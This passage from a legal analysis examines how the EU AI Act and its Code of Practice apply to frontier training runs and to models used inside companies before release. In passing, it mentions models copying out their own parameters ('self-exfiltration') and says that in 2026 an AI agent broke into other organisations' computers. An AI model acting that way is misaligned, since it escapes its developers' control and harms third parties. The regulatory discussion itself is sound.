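Article 52 gives the Commission no power to approve or reject a training run, even one it considers reckless. The company does not have to wait for a reply before it starts training, and it can start before sending the notice if it is still within the two weeks. The Commission's decisions under this article concern only classification: whether to accept the company's arguments, whether to designate a model and whether to reassess a designation.

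The lawmakers intended the notice to prepare for a model's release, not to control its training. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of Recital 112, the information helps the AI Office anticipate the release of systemic-risk models and lets companies engage with the office early. The lawmakers considered this especially important for models that a company plans to release as open source, because compliance measures may be harder to apply once anyone can download the model. The Commission likewise wrote in its *General FAQ* that it expected discussions with companies to begin early in development, although Article 2(8) excludes development from the Act.

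EU merger control shows what a stronger duty would look like. Under the EU Merger Regulation of 2004, companies above certain turnover thresholds must notify the Commission of a merger, and with few exceptions may not complete it until the Commission has cleared it. The first review normally takes 25 working days, and an in-depth investigation adds at least 90 more. The Commission can clear the deal, accept commitments from the companies or prohibit it. A company that goes ahead too early risks a fine of up to 10% of its turnover, even if the merger turns out to be harmless.

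A first review of 25 working days, or five weeks, would fit into the hypothetical timeline, because notice 46 days before the start of training would give the Commission more than six weeks. The company would lose no training time unless the Commission opened an in-depth investigation.

The comparison with merger control is imperfect, because in a merger case the Commission can examine existing companies with known market shares, whereas before a training run there is no model to examine. The Commission could look at the company's forecasts, security and testing plans, but it would have to guess at the model's capabilities. A compulsory wait would also delay every large run to catch the few that might be dangerous, and companies compete partly on speed. These are reasons for lawmakers to hesitate over a standstill period, but they do less to justify asking companies for so little information,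 since a fuller notice would not delay anyone.

A company that fails to notify risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission could not impose these fines until August 2026.

### The threshold and the notices by late 2026

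The number of models above 10^25 FLOP has grown quickly. The research institute Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above the threshold. It estimated their compute from parameter counts, data sizes and hardware where companies had published them, and otherwise partly from benchmark performance. The count is undated, but it describes Veo 2, a Google video model from December 2024, as recent, so it is probably from 2025 and now too low. In a separate projection, Epoch AI dated the first model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025. It expected about 30 models above this higher level by the start of 2027, nearly as many as the earlier count found at or above 10^25 FLOP, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

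The threshold was meant to single out a handful of models but now covers a large group. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. By February 2026, a review of the threshold was among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold.

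The AI Omnibus did not settle the question either. It left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As of late November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold.

A higher threshold would make little difference to the largest runs. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, the hypothetical run would cross it on day 29 instead of day 3, but the company would still know this when planning the run and would have to notify just as early. The Commission would no longer be notified of models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Many of these no longer match the best models, and their developers can already try to rebut the presumption for each model. Raising the threshold would save the Commission and developers that work, but the Commission might miss an unusually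 efficient model.

Almost nothing is public about the notices the Commission has received. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a short answer from the European Commission about the changes of August 2026, says that companies must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, and that the AI Office has "received information" from providers since 2025. It does not give the number of notices, the companies that sent them or how long before the end of training the notices arrived. So outsiders cannot tell whether companies notify at the planning stage, as the guidelines ask, or shortly before release.

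Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission appears not to have published one by late November 2026. A list would at least show which models the Commission treats as systemic-risk, though to protect trade secrets it might leave out a model until the company had announced it.

The Commission also depends heavily on companies' own figures. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims such as how much compute a company has used.

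This would be difficult for a run still in progress without access to the company's records. Outside estimates such as Epoch AI's rely on published specifications or benchmark results, most of which appear only at release. A company could probably keep a run quiet for months unless an employee or supplier told the Commission.

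## 2025: duties that are said to apply during training

The Commission learns from a company's notice roughly how large a model will be, but the notice does not oblige the company to train the model carefully. Any such obligation has to come from Article 55, which sets extra duties for providers of systemic-risk models. Under the text in activemind.legal's *Article 55*, providers must carry out state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that may stem from a model's development. The rest of the article, reproduced in *General-purpose AI models*, covers incident reporting and security.

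Article 55 does not state when these duties begin. In July 2025, two weeks before they took effect, the Commission said that, in its view, they apply throughout training. If that is right, a company has to manage a model's risks for months before anyone outside the company can use it. But the Act excludes research and development before release, and the Commission did not explain how its view fits with that exclusion.

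### The lifecycle doctrine

The Commission bases its argument on the recitals, because the word "lifecycle" does not occur in Article 55. Under Recital 114, providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" and take appropriate measures along the model's entire lifecycle. Recital 115 also refers to the entire lifecycle when it covers cybersecurity, but adds the qualifier "if appropriate". The Commission then had to decide when a lifecycle begins, and chose the start of the large pre-training run.

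It defined the lifecycle so broadly because developers distil models, merge their parameters and quantise them (store the parameters less precisely to save memory), and it is hard to say when such work produces a new model. Counting everything built on one pre-training run as a single model avoids the problem, but it also makes a half-trained checkpoint legally the same model as the product that goes on sale months later.

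Companies must produce technical documentation and a public summary of the training content for models they place on the market. But the European Commission wants them to apply their copyright policy, and continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks, throughout a model's lifecycle. They can combine ongoing checks with more thorough ones at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". The Commission does not name these decisions, but they could sensibly include extending a run beyond its planned compute or giving a model access to tools during reinforcement learning.

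Even under the Commission's interpretation, the systemic-risk duties may not start on the first day. Under the guidelines, they apply once a model meets the condition for systemic risk, which for most companies means passing 10^25 FLOP. The large hypothetical run passes that threshold within three days, so the delay hardly matters. The smaller run passes it on day 29 and ends on day 35, so the company would have Article 55 duties for only the last six days of pre-training. The Commission could reply that "entire lifecycle" includes the first 29 days, but then a company would have systemic-risk duties before its model counts as a systemic-risk model.

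The AI Office also reads the duty to report serious incidents broadly. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission, the AI Office applies this definition to models too and adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of a model's parameters. Exfiltration means copying the parameters out of secure storage, and in self-exfiltration the model itself does the copying. Both can happen before a model is released, so this duty would matter during training if it applied then.

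Otherwise, the AI Office relies mostly on the informal cooperation it encourages during training, and it expects providers of systemic-risk models to report proactively. Companies have good reasons to cooperate because the Office can later fine them.

The guidelines also treated models already in training on 2 August 2025 as under the European Commission's authority. In its instructions to their developers, the Commission addressed companies training a model "with a view to placing it on the market". The Council had deleted nearly the same words from the definition of a provider in 2021.

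### Three ways to fit the duties and the exclusion together

Taken literally, Articles 2(8) and 3(63) exclude both the training and the unfinished model, so Article 55 does not apply during pre-training. The Commission quotes the Article 3(63) exception near the start of its guidelines but does not mention it a few pages later, when it sets out the lifecycle doctrine.

Legal scholars have not settled whether these duties apply during training. Christoph Winter, general editor of a scholarly commentary on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, says that many of the most important provisions on frontier AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation" (quoted in the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026). At least three interpretations are possible here.

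#### Duties only from release

The simplest reading is that a company has no Article 55 duties until it releases the model. This reading fits the Act's scope in Article 2, the definition of a provider, both exclusions, and Recital 97, under which the model duties apply once the model is on the market. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, supports much of this reading in a summary of his memorandum, where it places experimentation, pre-training and post-training outside the Act if they precede any deployment. In another copy of the summary, Apollo Research is more cautious, mentioning only experimentation and planning and writing that such activities "do not trigger per se" the application of the Act.

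Recital 114 is the main difficulty for the view that duties begin only at release. Under its text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers should perform the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", so that duty would have to begin before release. Article 55 also lists development as a source of systemic risk.

Both points can be answered. Evaluation could be a condition of lawful release, as a conformity assessment is for high-risk systems, without being a duty during training. "Development" could describe where a risk comes from rather than when the company must act on it, or it could mean further work on a model already on sale. Lawmakers also said so explicitly when they wanted a duty to arise during training. Article 52(1) requires notice when it becomes known that a model "will" meet the condition, while Article 55 has no such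 wording.

This last argument is the best one for the reading, but it also exposes a weakness. Article 52(1) imposes the notification duty on a "provider" of a general-purpose model when there may not yet be a provider or such a model under the Act's definitions. If lawmakers departed from the definitions there, a court may be reluctant to apply them strictly three articles later.

If a company never releases the model in the EU, this reading gives it no Article 55 duties at any stage. (Whether internal use can also bring a model under the Act is a separate dispute.)

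#### Duties during training if the company plans an EU release

The guidelines fit best with the view that a company has duties during training if it intends to release the model in the EU. This view explains why the Commission calls such companies providers and why it addressed those training "with a view to" release. It also explains Article 52(1) and Recital 112, since the companies whose notice would help the AI Office prepare are those planning a European launch.

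According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), the obligations apply from the start of pre-training once a model qualifies as general-purpose. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise describes the duties to assess and mitigate risk as continuous throughout the model's lifecycle, and as covering the risks of building the model into agents if the provider can reasonably foresee that use.

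This reading also makes practical sense. Security measures that begin at release can't recover parameters that someone stole two months earlier. A developer that finds a dangerous capability during pre-training can still change the training data for the rest of the run.

But Article 2(8) has no exception for development aimed at an EU release, and lawmakers dropped the Council's 2021 rule that covered research leading to a product. If a court relied on the word "lifecycle" in a recital to revive that rule, it would be using the recital to override an article.

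A test based on a company's plans would also be hard to apply. A company may not decide on a European launch until its final tests, or may record in its planning documents that the matter is open. If it planned an EU release and dropped the idea halfway through training, it would have had duties until then and could already have breached them. Another company that carried out an identical training run with equally dangerous results, but never planned an EU release, would have had no duties.

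#### Duties that look back from release

Under a third interpretation, a company has no Article 55 duties while it trains a model, but if it releases the model, it must be able to show that it managed the risks properly from the start of pre-training. Pistillo comes close to this view. He warns against confusing whether the Act covers internal deployment with what obligations providers may have before public release for models the Act does cover.

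Recital 25 supports the look-back reading, because the exclusion does not remove the developer's obligation to comply when it places the product on the market. Similarly, for high-risk systems, Article 17, which *Regulating AI Agents* quotes, requires a provider's quality management to include data work "performed before and for the purpose of the placing on the market". Collecting training data for an unreleased system falls within the exclusion as development, but the company must have procedures for that work if it is to sell the system lawfully. Opponents can answer that lawmakers stated this requirement expressly in Article 17 and could have done so in Article 55.

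The European Commission also told companies with models on the market before August 2025 that they need not retrain them if they cannot correct what they did in the past. Companies would not need this concession if their conduct during training could never count against them after release.

Applying these duties retrospectively would make a company answer for conduct to which the Act did not apply at the time. EU courts expect rules that carry fines to be clear enough for a company to foresee their effect. The company also could not undo what it did. If it had left its parameters badly protected for four months, the Commission would have to either treat the release as permanently unlawful, which seems disproportionate, or accept better security from then on, in which case applying the duties retrospectively would achieve little.

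A milder version of the duty would avoid most of these problems. At release, the company would need enough information from training, such as data records and results from earlier checkpoints, to support a credible risk assessment. If information were missing, the assessment would be defective, but the company would not be fined for the training itself.

On this reading, a provider would also have no Article 55 duties for a model it never released in the EU. It could train the model recklessly, find it too dangerous to sell, and not have to explain this to anyone under the article.

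#### Which reading is likely to prevail

The milder look-back version fits the text best. It leaves Article 2(8) fully effective and still gives meaning to the pre-release evaluations in Recital 114. But the Commission enforces the Act, and its guidelines favour duties during training. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that the guidelines, though non-binding, create "a de facto standard for compliance". A company that intends to sell in the EU and doesn't want to be the test case will probably behave as if the duties applied during training. If a company contests those duties, the Court of Justice will make the final decision.

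Under all three readings, a developer that never planned to release its model in the EU has no Article 55 duties while training it.

### What signatories of the Code promise during training

Article 55(2) lets providers use a code of practice to show that they comply, until the EU publishes a harmonised standard (a technical standard that carries a legal presumption of compliance). Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Only the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns systemic-risk models.

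*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states in the chapter's opening recital that signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before the model reaches the market. Companies that signed have therefore accepted the Commission's view in practice, whatever Article 55 requires.

However, the Code is a means of showing compliance with Article 55. If Article 55 does not apply during training, a signatory that breaks its promise during a training run may not have broken the law. The Code's glossary also defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk and gives priority to the Act's definitions, one of which excludes models still in development. But the drafters asked for the chapter to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which favours including training.

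#### Lighter evaluations along the way

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how it manages systemic risks across its models, including those in development. Under Measure 1.2, it must then carry out "lighter-touch" evaluations at set trigger points throughout each model's lifecycle. The signatory chooses these points and justifies them in the Framework. They can depend on, for example, elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development, or who has access to the model.

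In the hypothetical run of 145 days, a company that tested every four weeks would evaluate the model five times during pre-training. One that tested at each tenfold increase in compute, starting at 10^25 FLOP, would evaluate it only twice, on days 2.9 and 29, and would then train for nearly four months without another evaluation. Samwald and colleagues require "appropriate" trigger points but set no minimum number.

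The lighter evaluations can be fully automated and do not have to meet the chapter's quality standards for full evaluations. A model partway through pre-training may fail a test because it did not understand the request, even though post-training would soon bring out the ability being tested. The drafters call this under-elicitation and ask companies to allow for it with a safety margin.

In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. At a minimum, the company must do a full assessment before release. During training, it needs a deeper assessment only if the lighter tests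 or information about incidents show that one is needed.

#### Security from the first checkpoint?

Signatories also promise to protect their models and hardware throughout the model's lifecycle. They must at least aim to stop insiders and non-state attackers. Samwald and colleagues describe such non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders can include AI models that try to copy out their own parameters. Signatories may increase protection in stages as the model becomes more capable.

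A model needs no protection under this commitment while at least one openly downloadable model is more capable. This makes sense, because a thief could download the better model for free. The drafters apply the comparison to individual versions of a model, so a frontier model would probably be exempt in its first days or weeks of training. The exemption ends when the new model catches up with the best open one, and the company can only tell when that happens if it tests often enough.

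#### The Model Report

The AI Office gets its most detailed information from the Safety and Security Model Report, which a signatory prepares before release. Under Measure 7.1, the signatory describes the model's architecture, its training method and data, and how people have used it so far, including to develop or check other models. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory provides all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The signatory also compares the risks with and without safeguards, which gives the AI Office some idea of how dangerous the model was before safety training.

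Under one item in Measure 7.3, the company outlines in its report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, and how its more advanced future models may differ in capabilities and behaviour. It must normally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The AI Office may therefore learn something about a model in training from the report on its predecessor. But the outline only has to be "high-level", and the signatories have written acknowledgement that their plans may change.

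### Deadlines before and after release

Most of the chapter's deadlines depend on release, and only one starts with the notice to the Commission.

| What a signatory must do | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm its Framework | Within four weeks of the notice, and at least two weeks before release | Notice and release |
| Give the AI Office the Framework | Within five business days | The company's internal approval |
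| Complete a full risk assessment | Before release | Release |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Release |
| Make a first report of a serious incident | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Learning that the model was involved |

The hypothetical company that notified the Commission 46 days before pre-training would have to confirm its Framework at least 18 days before the start. The AI Office would have the document about a week later, 11 days before the start. If post-training then took six months, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4, the Model Report would be due around day 325, about 11 months after the Framework.

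The AI Office often learns less between the notice and release than this suggests, because a Framework covers a company rather than a single model. A developer that already has one can keep using it for its next training run, so the new notice may not lead to a new document. In that case, the AI Office would have an estimate of training compute, a general description of the company's procedures, and whatever the company volunteered until the model's release.

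With the extra 15 business days, a company could submit its Model Report as late as three weeks after release. The extension applies only if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company provides an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the risk landscape.

Incident reporting is the exception, since its deadlines don't depend on release. Samwald and colleagues give companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. If someone stole a half-trained model, a signatory would have five days to report the theft after learning that the model was involved. It would have to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it had resolved the incident, and file a final report within 60 days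 of resolving it. A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, has no such deadline, but it may force the company to review its Framework.

### Who has signed, and what the others must show

Twenty-six companies had signed when the Commission published its first list of signatories on 1 August 2025 (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic had signed and that Meta had declined. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

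By September 2026 the list had 21 full signatories, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*:

- the large American developers and technology companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI;
- Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Mistral AI, ServiceNow and WRITER;
- AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo and Pleias.

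xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Some names disappeared over time. Accexible, for example, was still on the European Commission's list in April 2026. Meta remains absent, as do the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. In July 2026 Meta did sign another code under the AI Act, announced by Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, but that one deals with labelling AI-generated content and has no bearing on training runs.

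The number of signatories is a poor guide to how much frontier training the Code covers. The chairs of the Safety and Security chapter assumed when writing it that only about 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the Code, and xAI has signed the Safety and Security chapter, so it covers much of Western frontier development.

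A company that has not signed the Code of Practice has the same duties under the Act as one that has. The European Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate its models "throughout the entire model lifecycle", which the Commission understands to include training. Meta, which has not signed, could face more questions during a training run than OpenAI, a signatory, because the AI Office knows less about Meta's procedures.

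Signatories benefit because the Commission concentrates on whether they keep their commitments, and may count those commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. But Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter's objectives that a signature is not proof of compliance. The Commission can also give the Code general validity in the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets uniform rules for applying a law, and it would then matter less who had signed.

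### Who decides that a run should stop

Measure 4.2 comes closest to a rule on stopping a training run. Signatories will "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, the company must take measures to reduce them before proceeding, even if the model is still in development.

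Under Measure 4.1, the company itself defines risk levels for each of the four specified risks, based on measurable capabilities. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached. The company must also describe in advance which safeguards each level requires. It has to justify its criteria, so it could not credibly declare every result acceptable, but Samwald and colleagues prescribe no capability at which all companies must stop.

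It is also unclear what stopping would involve. The examples under Measure 4.2 include withholding a model from the market, restricting access, adding safeguards and repeating the assessment. They don't include pausing a training run, although the list is not exhaustive. The more sensible interpretation is that the company may continue safety training but must stop making the model more capable until it has dealt with the risk. A ban on all further training would make little sense, because one of the safeguards the drafters recommend, teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, is itself training.

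Companies have a reason to stop training when they should, because a serious accident would hurt them too. They also know the model better than any regulator does and can act within minutes. But at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, leaving the hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips idle would cost them $4.8 million a day, and competitors would keep training.

The Code is meant to limit this conflict of interest through the company's own organisation. A signatory can comply by having a board committee oversee systemic risk and assigning the monitoring of that risk to at least one executive who does not run research or product development. That executive may argue for a pause, but the Code gives them no veto over colleagues who want to continue.

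The Code gives governments no veto over a company's decision to proceed. The company must explain in its Framework whether outside input, including from governments, affects that decision, and it can say that it doesn't. In its Model Report, the company explains how it made the decision and why it considered the risks acceptable, but the AI Office normally receives the report at release, long after the training run has ended. If the company never releases the model, it does not have to submit a Model Report.

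## 2025 to 2026: whether use inside the company brings a model under the Act

A company's staff may use a model for ordinary work, or to build its successor, long before the company releases it. If such use counts as putting a system into service or placing a model on the market, the exclusion for research and development ends when staff start using the model. Otherwise the Act does not apply to the model until its release, which may be months later or may never happen.

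In a May 2026 report that Pistillo cites, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the best models inside companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. A single model can stay inside a company for longer, as GPT-4 did for six months before its release.

Pistillo singles out one internal use of a model, building its successor, as potentially concerning. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on Gemini models, had made Google's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the language models AlphaEvolve runs on. Anthropic also uses existing Claude models to help develop future ones.

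The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. If the Act covers models in internal use, signatories must assess them for this ability while they are still in-house. If it doesn't, a company could use a model to build its successor and would not have to do a full risk assessment until it released one of the two.

### Four arguments for covering systems used in-house

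Pistillo finds four arguments in Article 2(1) for applying the Act to AI that only the developer's staff use. All four concern AI systems, such as ChatGPT, rather than the models inside them.

The most direct argument is that the company has put the system into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use in the Union" for its intended purpose. The Act does not define "supply", and Pistillo takes it to mean making available, as in other EU product laws. On that reading, a company that gives its EU staff access to an in-house coding agent supplies it for its own use. An internal tool may lack the instructions and sales material that normally specify a system's intended purpose. Pistillo answers that if the company meant the system for internal use, that is its intended purpose.

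This is the best of the four arguments, because lawmakers included own use in the definition. They had good reason to, since an employer that builds its own hiring software and uses it on applicants should not escape rules that would apply if it had bought the same software. The definition does not treat AI developers differently from other employers.

Pistillo also considers whether the company has placed the system on the market, which depends on what counts as a commercial activity. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The definition in the EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation covers goods for use in the trader's own business. If the term has the same meaning in the AI Act, a company could place a system on the market by giving it to its own engineers.

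Pistillo himself doubts that this reading fits the natural meaning of the words. It would erase most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service. One definition also refers to use "on the Union market", while the other refers only to use "in the Union".

A different argument is based on who uses the system. The Act applies to deployers (those who use a system under their own authority) established or located in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Pistillo suggests that the EU staff of a foreign company could be deployers when they use its internal coding agent. The deployer is more likely to be the company or its local subsidiary, since employees normally use such tools under their employer's authority. Either way, deployer status would add few duties for a frontier model, because most of the Act's duties for deployers concern high-risk systems.

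Finally, the Act applies to providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output. Pistillo's example is a foreign company that runs an AI research system outside the EU and shares the results with its European staff, who use them. The rule could reach much further. If an agent in California writes part of the software behind a chatbot, Europeans who use the chatbot are arguably using the agent's output. A court would probably look for a limit, such as requiring that someone in the EU receive the output directly.

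If the Act covered only the system, it would require little of a frontier developer unless the company used its agent for something high-risk. The systemic-risk duties apply to the model inside the agent, so the company's obligations depend mostly on whether the Act covers the model too.

### From the system to the model

Pistillo's main argument about models relies on Recital 97. Under that recital, when a provider builds its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". So if giving staff access to a coding agent puts the agent into service, the model inside it counts as placed on the market, and the Act's duties for models apply. The European Commission quotes the same sentence of the recital in section 3.1.3 of its guidelines.

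Pistillo argues that internal use at frontier companies usually involves such a system. To fix software, for example, a model's parameters are not enough. The model also needs at least a program that sends it requests and returns its answers, and usually access to the company's code and permission to run commands. In separate guidelines on the definition of an AI system, the Commission mentions hardware, software and interfaces for input and output, so even a simple chat window for staff would probably qualify as a system. A checkpoint that researchers only run through an automated test probably would not, because they are still testing it and have not put it into service.

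The main difficulty is the wording of Article 2(1)(a). Lawmakers listed both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but only placing on the market for models. The omission looks deliberate. Pistillo suggests, admittedly as speculation, that lawmakers may have seen no need to mention putting models into service because a model normally goes into use as part of a system.

A recital also cannot override an article, as Pistillo argues about Recital 109. He can reply that Recital 97 only explains what "placing on the market" means. But few people reading the definitions in Article 3 would guess that a company supplies the EU market by giving a tool to its own engineers, so his argument depends heavily on the recital. Article 3(63) doesn't settle the dispute, because it excludes models used for development before market placement, and the dispute is about when placement happens.

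Pistillo also argues that the opposite reading would have an odd result. The Act would never cover general-purpose models used only internally, or the systems containing them, but it would still cover weaker, specialised systems that companies use in-house. Google DeepMind's internal use of AlphaFold, its protein-structure predictor, would be closer to regulation than its use of an unreleased frontier model. The result is less odd if lawmakers meant to treat models leniently, and Pistillo acknowledges that Van Eecke and Regenhardt call the model duties a "light" version of those for systems. A court could also avoid the problem by applying the Act to the system and exempting only the model inside it.

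Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) also finds the objection from Article 2(1)(a) unpersuasive, but it summarises Pistillo's memorandum, so it is not independent support. Pistillo cites the chapter on Article 2 in the same legal commentary as similar to his on several points, including the odd result. It differs from his on the narrower question of how to treat a general-purpose model inside a system built only for scientific research. In May 2026, Pistillo still called the application of the Act to internal use an open question.

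### The exemption for purely internal processes

Another sentence in Recital 97 limits the argument considerably. It provides that the Act's duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a company uses its own model in "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, as long as this does not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes the sentence in a footnote but does not test his main argument against it.

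The European Commission's guidelines apply the same rule to decide which internal uses count as placing a model on the market. The last example in section 3.1.2 is a model that a company uses in "internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or in processes "that affect the rights of natural persons in the Union". Pistillo cites this example only as a model "used for internal processes", which suggests that any internal use is enough. The full example supports a narrower claim, that internal use brings a model under the Act if the company needs the model to serve its customers or if the use affects people's rights.

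The exemption is also hard to reconcile with the idea that every model in a staff tool counts as placed on the market. Pistillo himself argues that internal use usually runs through a system. If building a model into a system always counted as placing it on the market, the exemption would cover almost nothing, and the Commission would not have needed to attach conditions to its example. The words "in any case" suggest that the exemption takes priority over the general rule about a provider's own systems.

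Much therefore depends on what "essential" means, which neither the recital nor the guidelines define. The Commission says that its examples require case-by-case assessment. Some cases are fairly easy. An unreleased model that filters dangerous requests in the background is essential to a company's public chatbot if the chatbot can't run without it, but a model that staff use to summarise meetings isn't essential to the service.

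It is harder to say whether a coding agent is "essential" to a service. An agent may write most of the new code for a commercial chatbot, and the company may have reorganised its engineering teams around it. But the engineers could still write the code themselves, as they did a few years ago, only more slowly. Few coding agents qualify if "essential" means that the company could not provide the service at all without the model, but many would if it means that the company depends on the model to provide the service as it does now.

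It is even less clear that the exemption covers using the agent to build a successor. The company intends to sell the successor, so the work leads to a product for third parties. But nobody can buy that product yet, and the company could probably train it without the agent's help. On a strict reading, the exemption could therefore cover the use of AI that worries safety researchers most, at least while the successor is in training. A court that gave more weight to the purpose of the systemic-risk duties might decide otherwise, since Recital 110 lists models training other models as a risk.

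The condition about people's rights is easier to apply. A company that uses an unreleased model to rank job applicants or monitor individual employees affects their rights, even if no customer sees the result. The process must also be purely internal. It is no longer internal if an agent breaks into other organisations' computers, as happened in 2026, although this does not necessarily mean that the company has put the agent into service.

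The company itself first judges whether the exemption applies. If it decides that it does, it has no duty to tell the Commission why. An investigation might come only after a leak or an accident.

### A coding agent in California, then in Dublin

In this example, a US company trains a model on the timetable of the large hypothetical run (5 × 10^26 FLOP, with pre-training ending on day 145 and release on day 325). The company builds the model into a coding agent, which it gives to its engineers in California on day 200 and to staff in Dublin on day 230. The likely legal result depends on where and how the agent is used.

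| Who uses the agent, and for what | The agent, as an AI system | The model inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers in California, whose work stays in the US | Outside the Act | Outside the Act |
| Engineers in California, who send its code to colleagues in Dublin | Arguably under the Act, because of its output | Probably outside the Act |
| Engineers in Dublin, for an app that books meeting rooms | Probably under the Act | Probably exempt |
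| Engineers in Dublin, for the software behind the company's chatbot | Probably under the Act | Under the Act if the agent is essential |
| Recruiters in Dublin, to mark applicants' coding tests | Probably under the Act | Probably under the Act |

For the first 30 days, the company supplies nothing for use in the EU. If Dublin engineers use code that the agent wrote in California, the output argument may bring the agent under the Act, but using the code doesn't put the agent into service in the EU. Unless the agent is put into service there, Recital 97 gives no reason to treat the model as placed on the EU market.

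The European Commission's example of internal processes is somewhat ambiguous because it does not specify where the process has to take place. If the company's European chatbot depended on the agent in California, the Commission could try to apply the example. But the Commission also wants its examples interpreted in line with the Act's definitions, which require supply on the EU market.

Once the Dublin engineers have access, the company is supplying the agent for its own use in the Union. Whether the model duties apply then depends on what the engineers do with it. If the duties apply, they start 95 days before the planned release. The company must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places the model on the market, here before day 230. If it has signed the Code of Practice, it must normally also give the AI Office a Model Report by then.

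If internal use brought a model under the Act, the company would have to publish a summary of the model's training content, even if it had not announced the model. It would also have to prepare information for other companies that want to build the model into their products, although none of them can get it. Lawmakers evidently wrote these duties with products in mind, which is a reason to apply them cautiously to in-house tools. This matters less for the duties on risk and security.

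The company can avoid the problem by keeping the agent out of its Dublin office until release. Its Irish engineers would have to use an older model for 95 days, which would be inconvenient but not disastrous, and its staff in California could keep using the agent. So a rule that depends on where staff work may do more to keep new tools out of European offices than to make the tools safer.

Remote work makes the location harder to determine. An engineer in Dublin who logs in to a server in California uses the agent in Dublin, but the company might argue that it supplied the agent in California. Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret "in the Union".

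### A checkpoint in use while training continues

The Dublin engineers might start using a checkpoint from day 230 while the company continues reinforcement learning until day 300. If their use counts as placing a model on the market, the Act covers the checkpoint, though it may still not cover the training run that continues from it.

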